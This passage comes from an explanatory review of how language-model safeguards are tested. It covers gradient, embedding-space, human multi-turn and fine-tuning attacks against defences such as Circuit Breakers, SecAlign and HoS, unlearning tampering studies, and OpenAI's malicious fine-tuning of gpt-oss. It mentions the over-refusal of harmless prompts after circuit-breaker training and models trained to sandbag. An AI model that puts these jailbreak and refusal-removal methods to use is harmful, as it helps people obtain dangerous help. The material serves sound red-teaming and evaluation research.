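Nasr and colleagues ran the gradient attack only on RPO, where it reached 96% and reinforcement learning reached 98%. The attacker with the weights gained no visible advantage over one with log-probabilities, though a two-point difference on one defence is too little evidence to tell which method is stronger. The result fits the team's view that gradient attacks on text are still unreliable.

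Pandya and colleagues found a likely reason. At each step, GCG uses gradients to choose 512 promising single-token changes, measures how well each one works and keeps the best. They compared this with a version that picked the 512 changes at random, running both for 500 steps on 50 examples in a setting copied from tests of StruQ and a similar defence called SecAlign. Averaged over several runs, the two versions did about equally well.

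Both versions ranked the changes by the probability of the output the attacker wanted. An attacker with log-probabilities could therefore have run the random version and done about as well as one with the weights. White-box access added only the gradients, which barely improved the attack in this test.

Gradients are hard to use on text. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change in a vector, but replacing one token with another changes the vector a lot, so the prediction may be wrong. There are also far too many strings to try, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

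GCG has also often been given the wrong objective. It is usually used to find text that makes the model begin with a particular agreeable phrase, on the assumption that a harmful answer will follow. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GCG raised the chance of that opening above 60%, but the model then continued harmlessly. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judging attacks by how the model's response begins greatly overstates their success, and that GCG works less well on larger models.

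These are weaknesses of particular attacks, and better attacks may achieve more with the same access. Pandya and colleagues' own white-box attack, which targets the model's attention mechanism, reached a success rate of about 80% against SecAlign. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports careful white-box attacks that broke many defences almost completely.

### People against the search program

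The contest had 40 challenges, each pairing a model with a task and sometimes a defence. Participants didn't know whether a defence was present. They typed their injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. The sender of a malicious email normally sees neither, but could practise on their own account with the same product.

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of the combinations. The comparison favours the people, since up to 500 of them could try each challenge and the search attack had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. One succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

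On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. At those rates, an attacker would need about nine tries on average without MELON and about 250 with it. Both systems would count as broken in a study that recorded only whether any attack succeeded, but the difference would matter a lot to a provider that bans accounts.

Spotlighting showed no such benefit. On four of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. This is probably because the people who attacked the defended and undefended models differed in skill or practice, rather than because Spotlighting helped them. That possibility is a reason to be careful with MELON's figures too.

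### Attacks on the embedding vectors

An attacker with the weights can avoid the difficulties of text by changing the embedding vectors directly. Let E be the model's table of embeddings, with one row of D numbers per token, so that the tokens t₁ to tₙ become the rows E[t₁] to E[tₙ]. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker adds m vectors of their own, v₁ to vₘ, and chooses them to minimise

L(v) = −log P(y | E[t₁], …, E[tₙ], v₁, …, vₘ)

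Here y is the opening of the answer the attacker wants. A text attack can have the same aim, but the attacker must then choose each v from the rows of E instead of from all lists of D numbers.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, minimise L in small steps:

v ← v − α · sign(∇L(v))

The gradient ∇L(v) shows whether raising each number in v would raise or lower L. The attack moves every number a distance α in the direction that lowers L, then recalculates the gradient. Because the steps are small, the gradient usually predicts the change in L well. The attack also adjusts all the vectors at once, while GCG changes one token per step.

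Schwinn and colleagues found that optimising input vectors was orders of magnitude faster than earlier attacks on text. When they optimised the vectors separately for each request and checked the answers throughout, the attack succeeded on 99.4% to 100% of requests on all four models they tried. It also used less computing than fine-tuning the models to stop refusing, and succeeded at least as often.

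A customer of a closed model can't send such an input. The service accepts text and looks up the vectors itself, so every vector it uses for text is a row of E. The attacker could replace each of their vectors with the nearest row, but this often destroys the effect. Images give the attacker finer control, because they can adjust the pixels in small steps. But the service still calculates the vectors from the image, and the attacker still needs a source of gradients to know which pixels to change.

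### Circuit Breakers at each level of access

Circuit Breakers shows how much a safeguard's reputation can depend on the quality of the attack. Zou and colleagues wanted a method that would work against attacks nobody had thought of yet. They therefore trained the model on harmful answers, whatever request had led to them. In simplified form, the training minimises

c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + c₂ · ‖h − h₀‖

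Here h stands for the model's activations and h₀ for the original model's activations on the same text. The first term applies to harmful text and pushes h towards a right angle with h₀. The second term applies to harmless text and keeps h close to h₀. A model trained this way tends to produce gibberish if it starts a harmful answer.

The table shows results for the method on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, though Nasr and colleagues don't name the model they used. The figures are useful because several teams attacked the same method with different levels of access, but they are dated, and much larger models have since replaced this one.

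| Test | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original test (2024), GCG | Full weights, text input | 2.5% |
| Original test (2024), prefilling | Start of the answer | 3.3% |
| Original test (2024), embedding-space attack | Full weights | 9.6% |
| Embedding-space re-test (2024) | Full weights | 100% |
| Six automated attacks combined (2024) | Full weights for two of them, text output for four | 8.3% |
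| People (2024) | Chat window | 51.7% |
| GCG with a better target (2025) | Full weights, text input | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning (2025) | Log-probabilities | 100% |

Zou and colleagues described the embedding-space attack as unrealistically strong, but it succeeded less than 10% of the time. A person with a chat window, who would seem likely to do worse, succeeded about five times as often because the embedding-space attack had been badly tuned.

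Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the 9.6% success rate reflected a weak attack, because in other fields attacks that can change a network's inputs without limit normally succeed every time. They raised the rate to 51.7% with a different optimiser and a better starting point for the vectors. Checking 20 answers per request, spread over the course of the attack, raised it to 100% without further tuning.

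Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% attack success rate on three models without circuit breakers. An attack that always succeeds gives a conservative estimate, but it can't show whether one safeguard is better than another. They recommend it as a sanity check, so a tester who gets a low success rate should look for a fault in the attack before crediting the defence.

The human result comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), which gave experienced red-teamers a chat interface without log-probabilities or prefilling. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people tried for at most 30 minutes each. A successful attack on Circuit Breakers took 13.9 minutes on average. GCG, an automated attack that used the model's weights, succeeded on 2.9% of the same requests.

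Unlike the automated attacks, the red-teamers could spread a request over several messages, and more than 90% of their successful attacks did so. Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for conversations with a single request, so some of the gap between the red-teamers and the automated attacks reflects the limits of that claim rather than the attackers' skill. But real customers can send as many messages as they like, and a test with one message would have missed the problem even if the attackers had gradients or free vectors.

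Li and colleagues also attacked Cygnet, a more heavily protected version that Gray Swan offered through an API. Cygnet had done better than the plain Circuit Breakers model in the original automated tests, where GCG had a 0% success rate against it. Human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, a higher rate than against the plain model. A developer who used the automated results to choose between the two would have picked the one that people broke more often.

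Cygnet's result also depended on the interface. Its chat page ended the conversation when the circuit breaker detected harmful content, but the API let users continue. Including jailbreaks that worked only after the chat page would have ended the conversation raises the success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%.

In 2025 Geisler and colleagues modified GCG to optimise for the harmfulness of the whole answer instead of for one agreeable opening. This raised its success rate against Circuit Breakers from 2% to 50% with the same access. Nasr and colleagues then reached 100% without gradients.

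More access doesn't help if the attack is too rigid. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Inserting fixed values into the activations recovered 99% of the ability from an ordinary model of this kind. After circuit-breaking training, the same method recovered none, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. According to the paper, embedding-space attacks tuned to each input do break circuit breakers in jailbreak tests.

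The method may also have been less practical than its first tests suggested. Zou and colleagues reported almost no loss of ability on standard benchmarks, but Thompson and Sklar soon found in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* that the refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts had risen from 4% to 38.5%.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Some researchers think white-box tests measure the wrong thing. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this case about image recognition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Hundreds of researchers were studying changes to images too small for people to see, often in the name of security, but few could name an attacker who needed them. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but they can crop the picture or film a television screen because their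 viewers don't mind visible changes.

Gilmer and colleagues proposed that researchers state their threat model, including who moves first, and that anyone claiming to study security also give at least one convincing real example of an attacker who fits it. An embedding-space attack on a closed model would not meet the second requirement, because customers can't send embeddings to it.

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues stated the objection in the title of a 2022 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". They worked with industry and couldn't identify a real attacker who computed gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, and adds that defending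 such software against gradient attacks is expensive and brings little benefit.

The objection is even stronger for closed language models. The attacker can't compute gradients on the target and has little reason to want them, because people and search programs get good results with text. Testers who spend time on a gradient attack could have spent it on the attacks that customers will try. A developer who trains the model to resist unrealistic inputs may also make it refuse more harmless requests.

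One reply is that attackers use simple methods because simple methods still work. If a safeguard stops those methods, some attackers will try harder, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. An early example is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around seven of nine image-classifier defences from a single conference. Those defences worked mainly by making the usual gradients useless, and the attackers found other ways to calculate how to change the image.

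Gilmer and colleagues' question about who moves first supports this reply. If attackers had to commit to one method first, a developer could collect examples and train a filter to recognise them. In practice the developer releases the safeguard first, and attackers can study it for as long as it stays in use.

Gradient tests may also approximate attacks that don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to Apruzzese and colleagues by assuming that a real attacker would run a similar search with random changes. In that study, the gradient helped find the important parts of a file, so a real attacker without it would probably need more tries. Pandya and colleagues' comparison suggests that the difference can be very small for language models, provided the attacker can see log-probabilities.

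The other reply is that researchers can't control where people use a defence. Zou and colleagues released the code and weights for Circuit Breakers, so anyone who downloaded those models could run an embedding-space attack on them, even though that attack was unrealistic against Cygnet's API. Someone who proposes a general method should therefore report white-box results, including for embedding-space attacks if others may use the method on open weights.

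A company testing its own closed service needs this less, because it knows what its customers can send. The results from the twelve defences suggest that it should first spend its money on skilled people and adaptive search, with several messages per conversation. Gradient attacks are worth adding when the company wants to know how the safeguard might fail against better attacks later, or when attackers could practise on a similar open-weight model.

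## Sixty-five models attacked through prompts and through weights

A company that sells a closed model may still test it with attacks that need the weights, hoping for a conservative estimate, meaning a success rate at least as high as any customer could reach. The estimate can be too low, though, because in the Circuit Breakers results people with a chat window succeeded more often than several attacks that used the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 65 versions of one model. The results support it fairly well, provided the extra access includes fine-tuning.

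### Why extra access should raise the result

Stephen Casper argues that testers should have more access than customers because nobody can try every possible prompt, so a model may give worse answers than any a tester finds. Structural engineers can't foresee every load either, so they design buildings to bear several times what they expect, and Casper proposes a similar margin for language models. If a model resists attackers who can edit its activations or weights, it is probably even harder to attack through text alone.

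The comparison with buildings is limited because attacks, unlike loads, don't lie on a single scale. A floor that holds ten tonnes will hold five, but a model that withstands an edit to its activations may still fail when an attacker patiently talks to it.

A stricter version of the argument doesn't need the analogy. Let B be the set of attacks open to a black-box attacker, W the set open to a white-box attacker, and s(a) the success rate of attack a. Someone who has the weights can also send ordinary prompts, so W contains everything in B, and therefore

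max{s(a) : a in W} ≥ max{s(a) : a in B}

This is certain, but it is about the best attack that exists. A tester knows only the best attack they tried. In an invented example, four attacks work on a model:

| Attack | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | Text output | 30% |
| Conversation over several messages | Text output | 60% |
| Gradient search for added text | Full weights | 20% |
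| Fine-tuning | Full weights | 95% |

A customer can reach 60%. A tester who has the weights but runs only the gradient search reports 20%, and adding the reworded request raises that to 30%, half of what the customer can reach. Fine-tuning gives 95%, which is above the customer's 60% but would also be above 6%, so the tester still doesn't know how well the model holds up against customers.

One easy precaution is to also run the strongest known text attacks and report the highest figure. The result is then at least as high as any known attack would give, though an unknown attack could still do better. For language models, a person may well be the one to think of that attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that automated attacks on image classifiers consistently found the worst case and outperformed people, whereas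 the best attacks on language models often come from human experts.

The tester should also send the harmful requests without any attack. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong et al., 2025) found that Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests but to 24.8% on average under black-box attacks. An elaborate prompt can confuse a model that barely refuses, so a tester who skipped the plain requests could report a lower rate of harmful answers than anyone could get by asking directly.

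### What has to stay the same

The inequality also assumes that both attackers target the same system and want the same thing from it, so that s(a) measures the same thing for both.

A tester with the weights often attacks the bare model, without the filters that surround it in service. That usually raises the success rate, so the test errs on the safe side. But a service can also have settings that make an attack easier. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose reasoning length users can adjust. The best attack they tried succeeded 10% of the time at the medium setting and 36% at the low one. A tester who used only the medium setting would have badly underestimated the risk at the low one.

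A mismatch between what a test measures and what an attacker wants is easier to miss. Many tests use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them, but an attacker usually wants written instructions. Multiple-choice scores may overstate or understate how well a model can explain a whole procedure.

Two further conditions apply when the attacker changes the model itself. The first is that the change doesn't damage the model. A fine-tuned model may stop refusing but give worse answers than the original would give after a successful jailbreak, in which case the test underestimates the attacker. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for tampering attacks, therefore measures general knowledge and reasoning alongside harmfulness. Rando and colleagues note that an attacker doesn't need the model to keep all its abilities as long as it provides the harmful information. The ability the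 attacker wants matters most, and a tester who has a version of the model without refusal training can compare the tampered model with it.

The second is that the change doesn't teach the model anything new. If the training examples contain the answers, the success rate reflects the examples more than the model. Only damage threatens the claim that the estimate is conservative, because damage can make the estimate too low, while teaching makes it too high. But a result that comes from teaching is useless for judging a safeguard, because an attacker who already has the answers doesn't need the model.

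This problem is worst for unlearning, which means training a model to lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject. A successful fine-tuning attack might recover knowledge that was only hidden, or it might teach the subject again. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), attacks that trained on the examples the model was supposed to forget were strong, while those that used indirect substitutes recovered far less. This result doesn't show which explanation is right, because training on the original examples could do either.

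*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) offers better evidence that the knowledge was still there. Fine-tuning on a few examples related to the forgotten material fully restored it, while unrelated examples didn't. Training on biology texts also restored forgotten cybersecurity knowledge. Those texts can't have taught the model how to attack computers, so at least the cybersecurity knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

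### How the 65 models were made and attacked

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. They saved eight versions during each training run, which gave 64 models. The 65th was a model another team had already published.

Knowledge remaining after unlearning was measured with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The original model got 70% right, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. The goal of every attack was to raise an unlearned model's score.

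Five attacks changed only the prompt. GCG and another program, AutoPrompt, searched for text with the help of gradients, and a third program used token probabilities. In the fourth attack a language model wrote the text, and in the fifth the researchers wrote it themselves. The other six attacks tampered with the model:

- Two adjusted the embedding vectors or the activations in a later layer.
- One, called pruning, removed the 15% of weights that seemed least important.
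- One fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text.
- Two fine-tuned it on biology papers, either by changing all the weights or by training a small set of added weights, a method known as LoRA.

GCG and AutoPrompt, the most effective of the five prompt attacks, both need the model's weights to find their attack text, so comparing prompts with tampering doesn't quite compare black-box with white-box attackers. A customer of a closed model could use the text once somebody had found it, but to find it themselves they would have to search on another model whose weights they had.

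Each prompt attack also had to use the same text for every question. Che and colleagues chose this rule because text tuned to a single question might push the model towards the right letter even if it didn't know the answer. The rule makes sense for measuring knowledge, but it made the prompt attacks weaker than those of an attacker who adapts each request.

### Fine-tuning won on 64 of 65

For each unlearning method, the table gives the scores of the version with the best balance between forgetting and general ability. The last column is the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model answers open-ended questions. Representation rerouting is the method behind Circuit Breakers, applied here to biology.

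| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
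| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Across all 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64. It was cheap, too. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 runs of the model to develop its text, while the paper puts fine-tuning at no more than 16 training steps. (Its own list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps, but even those are tiny by comparison.)

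Two results suggest that the training mostly recovered old knowledge. No unlearned model in the table scored above 71% after tampering, which is about the original model's score before tampering. On six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 percentage points, and one step on harmless text seems unlikely to teach a model that much about dangerous biology.

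The figure of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it seems, because eight versions saved from one training run have a lot in common. The evidence is closer to eight cases than to 65. All the versions also come from the same small model. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently, so the result may not carry over to a frontier model with hundreds of times as many weights.

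The original model, which isn't one of the 65, is an exception. The best prompt attack on it reached 75%, and the best tampering attack reached 71%. The model had no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to restore, so fine-tuning had no advantage over a good prompt.

### Secret attacks and longer conversations

Five published prompt attacks are weak evidence about the attacks people will invent later, so Che and colleagues added one that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private. Only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat this private attack on 60 of the 65 models. The private attack did better on the other five, so a tester who used the fine-tuning result as an upper bound on attack success would have set the bound too low.

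They also checked whether tampering results on WMDP-Bio could predict performance on a different biology test from the institute. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). After the researchers accounted for this, most of the tampering attacks added little predictive power. A tester therefore can't safely assume that the result of attacking a model on one set of questions applies to another set, even within the same subject.

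A second experiment used nine models, which were either Llama 3 8B Instruct itself or other people's adaptations of it. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning did better than the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight refusing models, but again not on the model with no safeguard to remove.

Fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that spreads a request over several messages. The tampering tests used only one message. The inequality still holds, because someone with the weights could have fine-tuned the model and then held a conversation with it. But the tester would have had to try that combination. Testing over several messages matters because the people who broke Circuit Breakers mostly did so that way.

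### Predicting the worst prompt attack

An upper limit is of little help to a developer who wants to estimate how bad the worst prompt attack will be. Che and colleagues tried to predict this from the results of a few other attacks. They fitted a formula to the models from all but one unlearning method, then tested it on the models from the remaining method.

Predictions based on four prompt attacks correlated with actual results at r = 0.77. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation to 0.83. The square of r gives the share of the variation that a prediction explains, which rose modestly from about 59% to about 69%. Tampering attacks didn't help at all in predicting the average prompt attack.

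The gain might be larger for a truly new attack. The prompt attacks in the study produced very similar results, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so unsurprisingly they predicted one another well. A future attack may resemble them less. The researchers give this explanation for why their test may understate the value of tampering attacks. It's plausible, but a new attack might not resemble the tampering attacks either.

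The tampering attacks that tracked the prompt attacks were mostly the milder ones: changes to embeddings and activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia. Pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning also tracked the institute's private attack. Fine-tuning on biology was better at setting an upper limit. A tester who wants both an upper limit and a way to compare models probably needs both kinds of tampering.

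### A ceiling that rises with better attacks

Even when attackers have full access to the weights, their highest success rate depends on how good the available attack algorithms are. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 earlier algorithms with new ones that AI agents developed, testing them on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that serves as a filter. With the same access and computing budget, the best earlier algorithm got 48% of 40 harmful requests past the filter, and the agents' best algorithm got 80%.

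The 80% is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the most successful of about 100 algorithms on those same 40 requests, and each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. But a second, independent run reached 75%, so luck can't explain most of the difference. A developer who had tested this filter with every published algorithm and taken 48% as the maximum would have been wrong within months.

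Each attack had a compute budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Counting FLOPs makes it possible to compare attacks that work very differently. A step that calculates gradients takes more computation than one that only runs the model, and counting queries would hide that difference.

Shilov and colleagues gave each attack on gpt-oss-20b a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The model uses about 3 billion weights for each token, and a common rule of thumb is two operations per weight. Running the model once on a 1,000-token prompt therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² operations, so the budget is enough for roughly 17,000 runs. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so it could finish the whole attack in a little under two minutes, or several minutes at more realistic speeds.

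HoS, the defence they were testing, reduces how much the model's calculations draw on untrusted text such as web pages. They compared it with SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore instructions in such text, and with the undefended model. They first ran an attack from *Claudini* unchanged, then had an AI agent adapt it to HoS.

On 100 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles work such as email and banking, the unchanged attack succeeded 71% of the time against SecAlign and 55% against no defence. A developer would have concluded from this that SecAlign made the model easier to attack. With the adapted attack, the rates were 83% and 82%, so SecAlign showed no clear sign of helping or hurting.

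On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the effect on HoS itself was much larger. The unchanged attack succeeded on 2 of 100 goals and the adapted one on 90. Both attacks had access to the weights and 10¹⁷ FLOPs per goal. A tester who ran only the unchanged attack could have truthfully reported that HoS withstood a white-box attack with one of the strongest algorithms available.

The budget leaves out the compute needed to adapt the attack. The agent tried 50 versions on six examples each, at 10¹⁷ FLOPs per example, which comes to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 300 times the budget for a single attack. One chip running at a realistic speed could still do this in about a day, and only the first attacker has to do it, because others can reuse the method once somebody publishes it.

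These tests take more compute on larger models. For Llama 3.3 70B, Shilov and colleagues raised the budget to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per attack, which limited them to 20 examples. The adapted attack succeeded on 12 without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with HoS. Both defences seem to help, but a difference of one example is too small to show which is better.

### When every model fails

Using a very strong attack keeps a tester from setting the ceiling too low, but it may produce the same result for every safeguard. After tampering, seven of the eight unlearning methods in Che and colleagues' table scored between 57% and 71%, not far from the original model's 70%. If a developer required a closed model to pass this test, almost every safeguard would fail, including ones that work well against customers.

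Only TAR, which trains a model to resist fine-tuning, withstood the tampering attacks. It also left the model barely able to write fluent answers, with an MT-Bench score of 1.2, so a developer who chose a method by its tampering results alone would have picked a practically unusable model.

With TAR left out, RMU does better than representation rerouting under tampering (57% against 66%), but worse under prompt attacks (34% against 28%). The prompt-attack comparison is more relevant for a closed service that doesn't offer fine-tuning.

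*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) gives an extreme example of how far a ceiling can be from what a customer could do. Unlearning cut a small model's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to zero. Retraining brought it back to 78.2, but prompt attacks and other methods that didn't change the weights couldn't recover the knowledge. This unlearning would be a failure for anyone planning to publish the weights, while a company that keeps them secret might reasonably be satisfied with it. Better prompts could still recover the knowledge, though.

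Rando and colleagues see a similar problem in unlearning research, whose threat models they call "overly strong". Researchers first asked whether unlearning could stop anyone from reaching dangerous knowledge, so they let the attacker fine-tune the model and interfere with its internals. Protecting a model against all of these attacks is far harder than protecting it against prompts. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers state in their papers whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to understand the science. If no attacker can fine-tune a particular model, testing it with a fine-tuning attack mainly serves the scientific purpose.

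Measuring the compute an attack needs can preserve some of the information that a final success rate loses. On InjecAgent, the adapted attack eventually reached a success rate of 90% or more against all three versions of gpt-oss-20b. But reaching 50% took 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs against HoS, at least three times as much as against the other two, which each took less than 10¹⁶. This is a real difference between the defences, but it would hardly deter someone with the weights, who would wait perhaps a minute or two longer.

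Shilov and colleagues also ran a black-box attack on the same 100 goals, using a language model that they had trained to write injections:

| Attack on gpt-oss-20b | No defence | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, best of the attackers tried | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| White-box, adapted to HoS | 95% | 100% | 90% |

Without a defence, the black-box attack did slightly better than the white-box one, so even a carefully developed attack on the weights didn't give a strict upper limit on attack success. With HoS, the white-box result was nine times as high as the black-box result. HoS would therefore look excellent to a developer who saw only the black-box results (top row) and nearly worthless to one who saw only the white-box results (bottom row).

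The 10% figure for a black-box attacker isn't firm either. It came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. The one trained against HoS managed only 3%, probably because it succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. A better training method might produce a much stronger attacker. The true risk from an outsider without the weights lies between 10% and the success rate of the best possible white-box attack, which is at least 90%. Another white-box test could only change the top of that range. The developer would need to spend the money on stronger black-box attacks to find out how much protection HoS gives a closed product.

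## gpt-oss, fine-tuned by its own developer to be as dangerous as possible

Attackers ordinarily have full access to an open-weight model's weights, and removing its refusals no longer takes much skill. The Financial Times used a free tool, Heretic, to remove refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by the same method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

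Testing whether a model's refusals hold is therefore a poor measure of the risk of publishing its weights. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it tested how much harm the larger model could do after someone removed its refusals and trained it further in dangerous subjects. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this test malicious fine-tuning.

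Meta had reported no tampering tests for Llama 2 or Llama 3. Wallace and colleagues cite Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as releases whose developers estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Such estimates can be very misleading. In OpenAI's own tests, the released gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% on a set of long questions about creating biological threats, because it always refused. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the experts' level of roughly 20%.

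### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The assumed attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for successful answers), the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They can train an existing model a lot further but can't build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

This budget is generous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, so an attacker with a few million dollars is probably limited more by expertise than by money.

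Most people who want to misuse a model lack its developer's skills and resources, but only one capable group needs to fine-tune the model, because it can publish the altered version for everyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about low-resource users, who can download a version that a professional team has already modified. The tester should therefore plan for the strongest attacker who might share their results, even if novices are the main worry.

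### How the two versions were made

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI trained the biology version to search the web while it reasoned, because it had found that browsing greatly improved results on biological risk tests. The training data combined public datasets with private ones, some made with outside experts. Compared with experts, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used OpenAI's o3 to insert errors into published procedures and trained the model to spot them.

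OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model had a web browser and a command line with standard security tools, but OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below "High" capability in both areas. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, and also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the cybersecurity tests, it used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

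### Results by evaluation

| Evaluation | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Above their level of about 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on biology knowledge | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
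| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures | Below the expert level of 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab procedures | Below the expert level of 36.4% | Lower | Clearly better |
| Four biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | Not reported for the set as a whole | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
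| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | No human figures | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | No human figures | Both 0% | Not compared |

The figures mostly come from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, so they differ a little from those in the model card. In the model card, o3 is also ahead on the multiple-choice questions. The results for the simulated networks differ too. Wallace and colleagues imply that hints led to some successes, while the model card reports none even with hints.

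The biology result is less reassuring than "below o3" suggests. OpenAI knew that o3 was below High, but not by how much, and the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. Less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology. There is stronger evidence that the fine-tuned model was below High: it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

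Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. The fine-tuned version didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. Most failures came from general problems such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI also tried training gpt-oss on another model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points.

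More tries could still help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of solving a challenge at least once in k tries with

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

With α at 1, this is the usual formula for independent tries. A smaller α means the tries tend to fail in the same way, so each extra one adds less. With p at 5%, for example, reaching 75% would take about 27 independent tries, but about 730 with α at 0.5.

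For the professional challenges, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 tries. An attacker searching downloaded source code for vulnerabilities could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed long before then.

### The release decision and its reviewers

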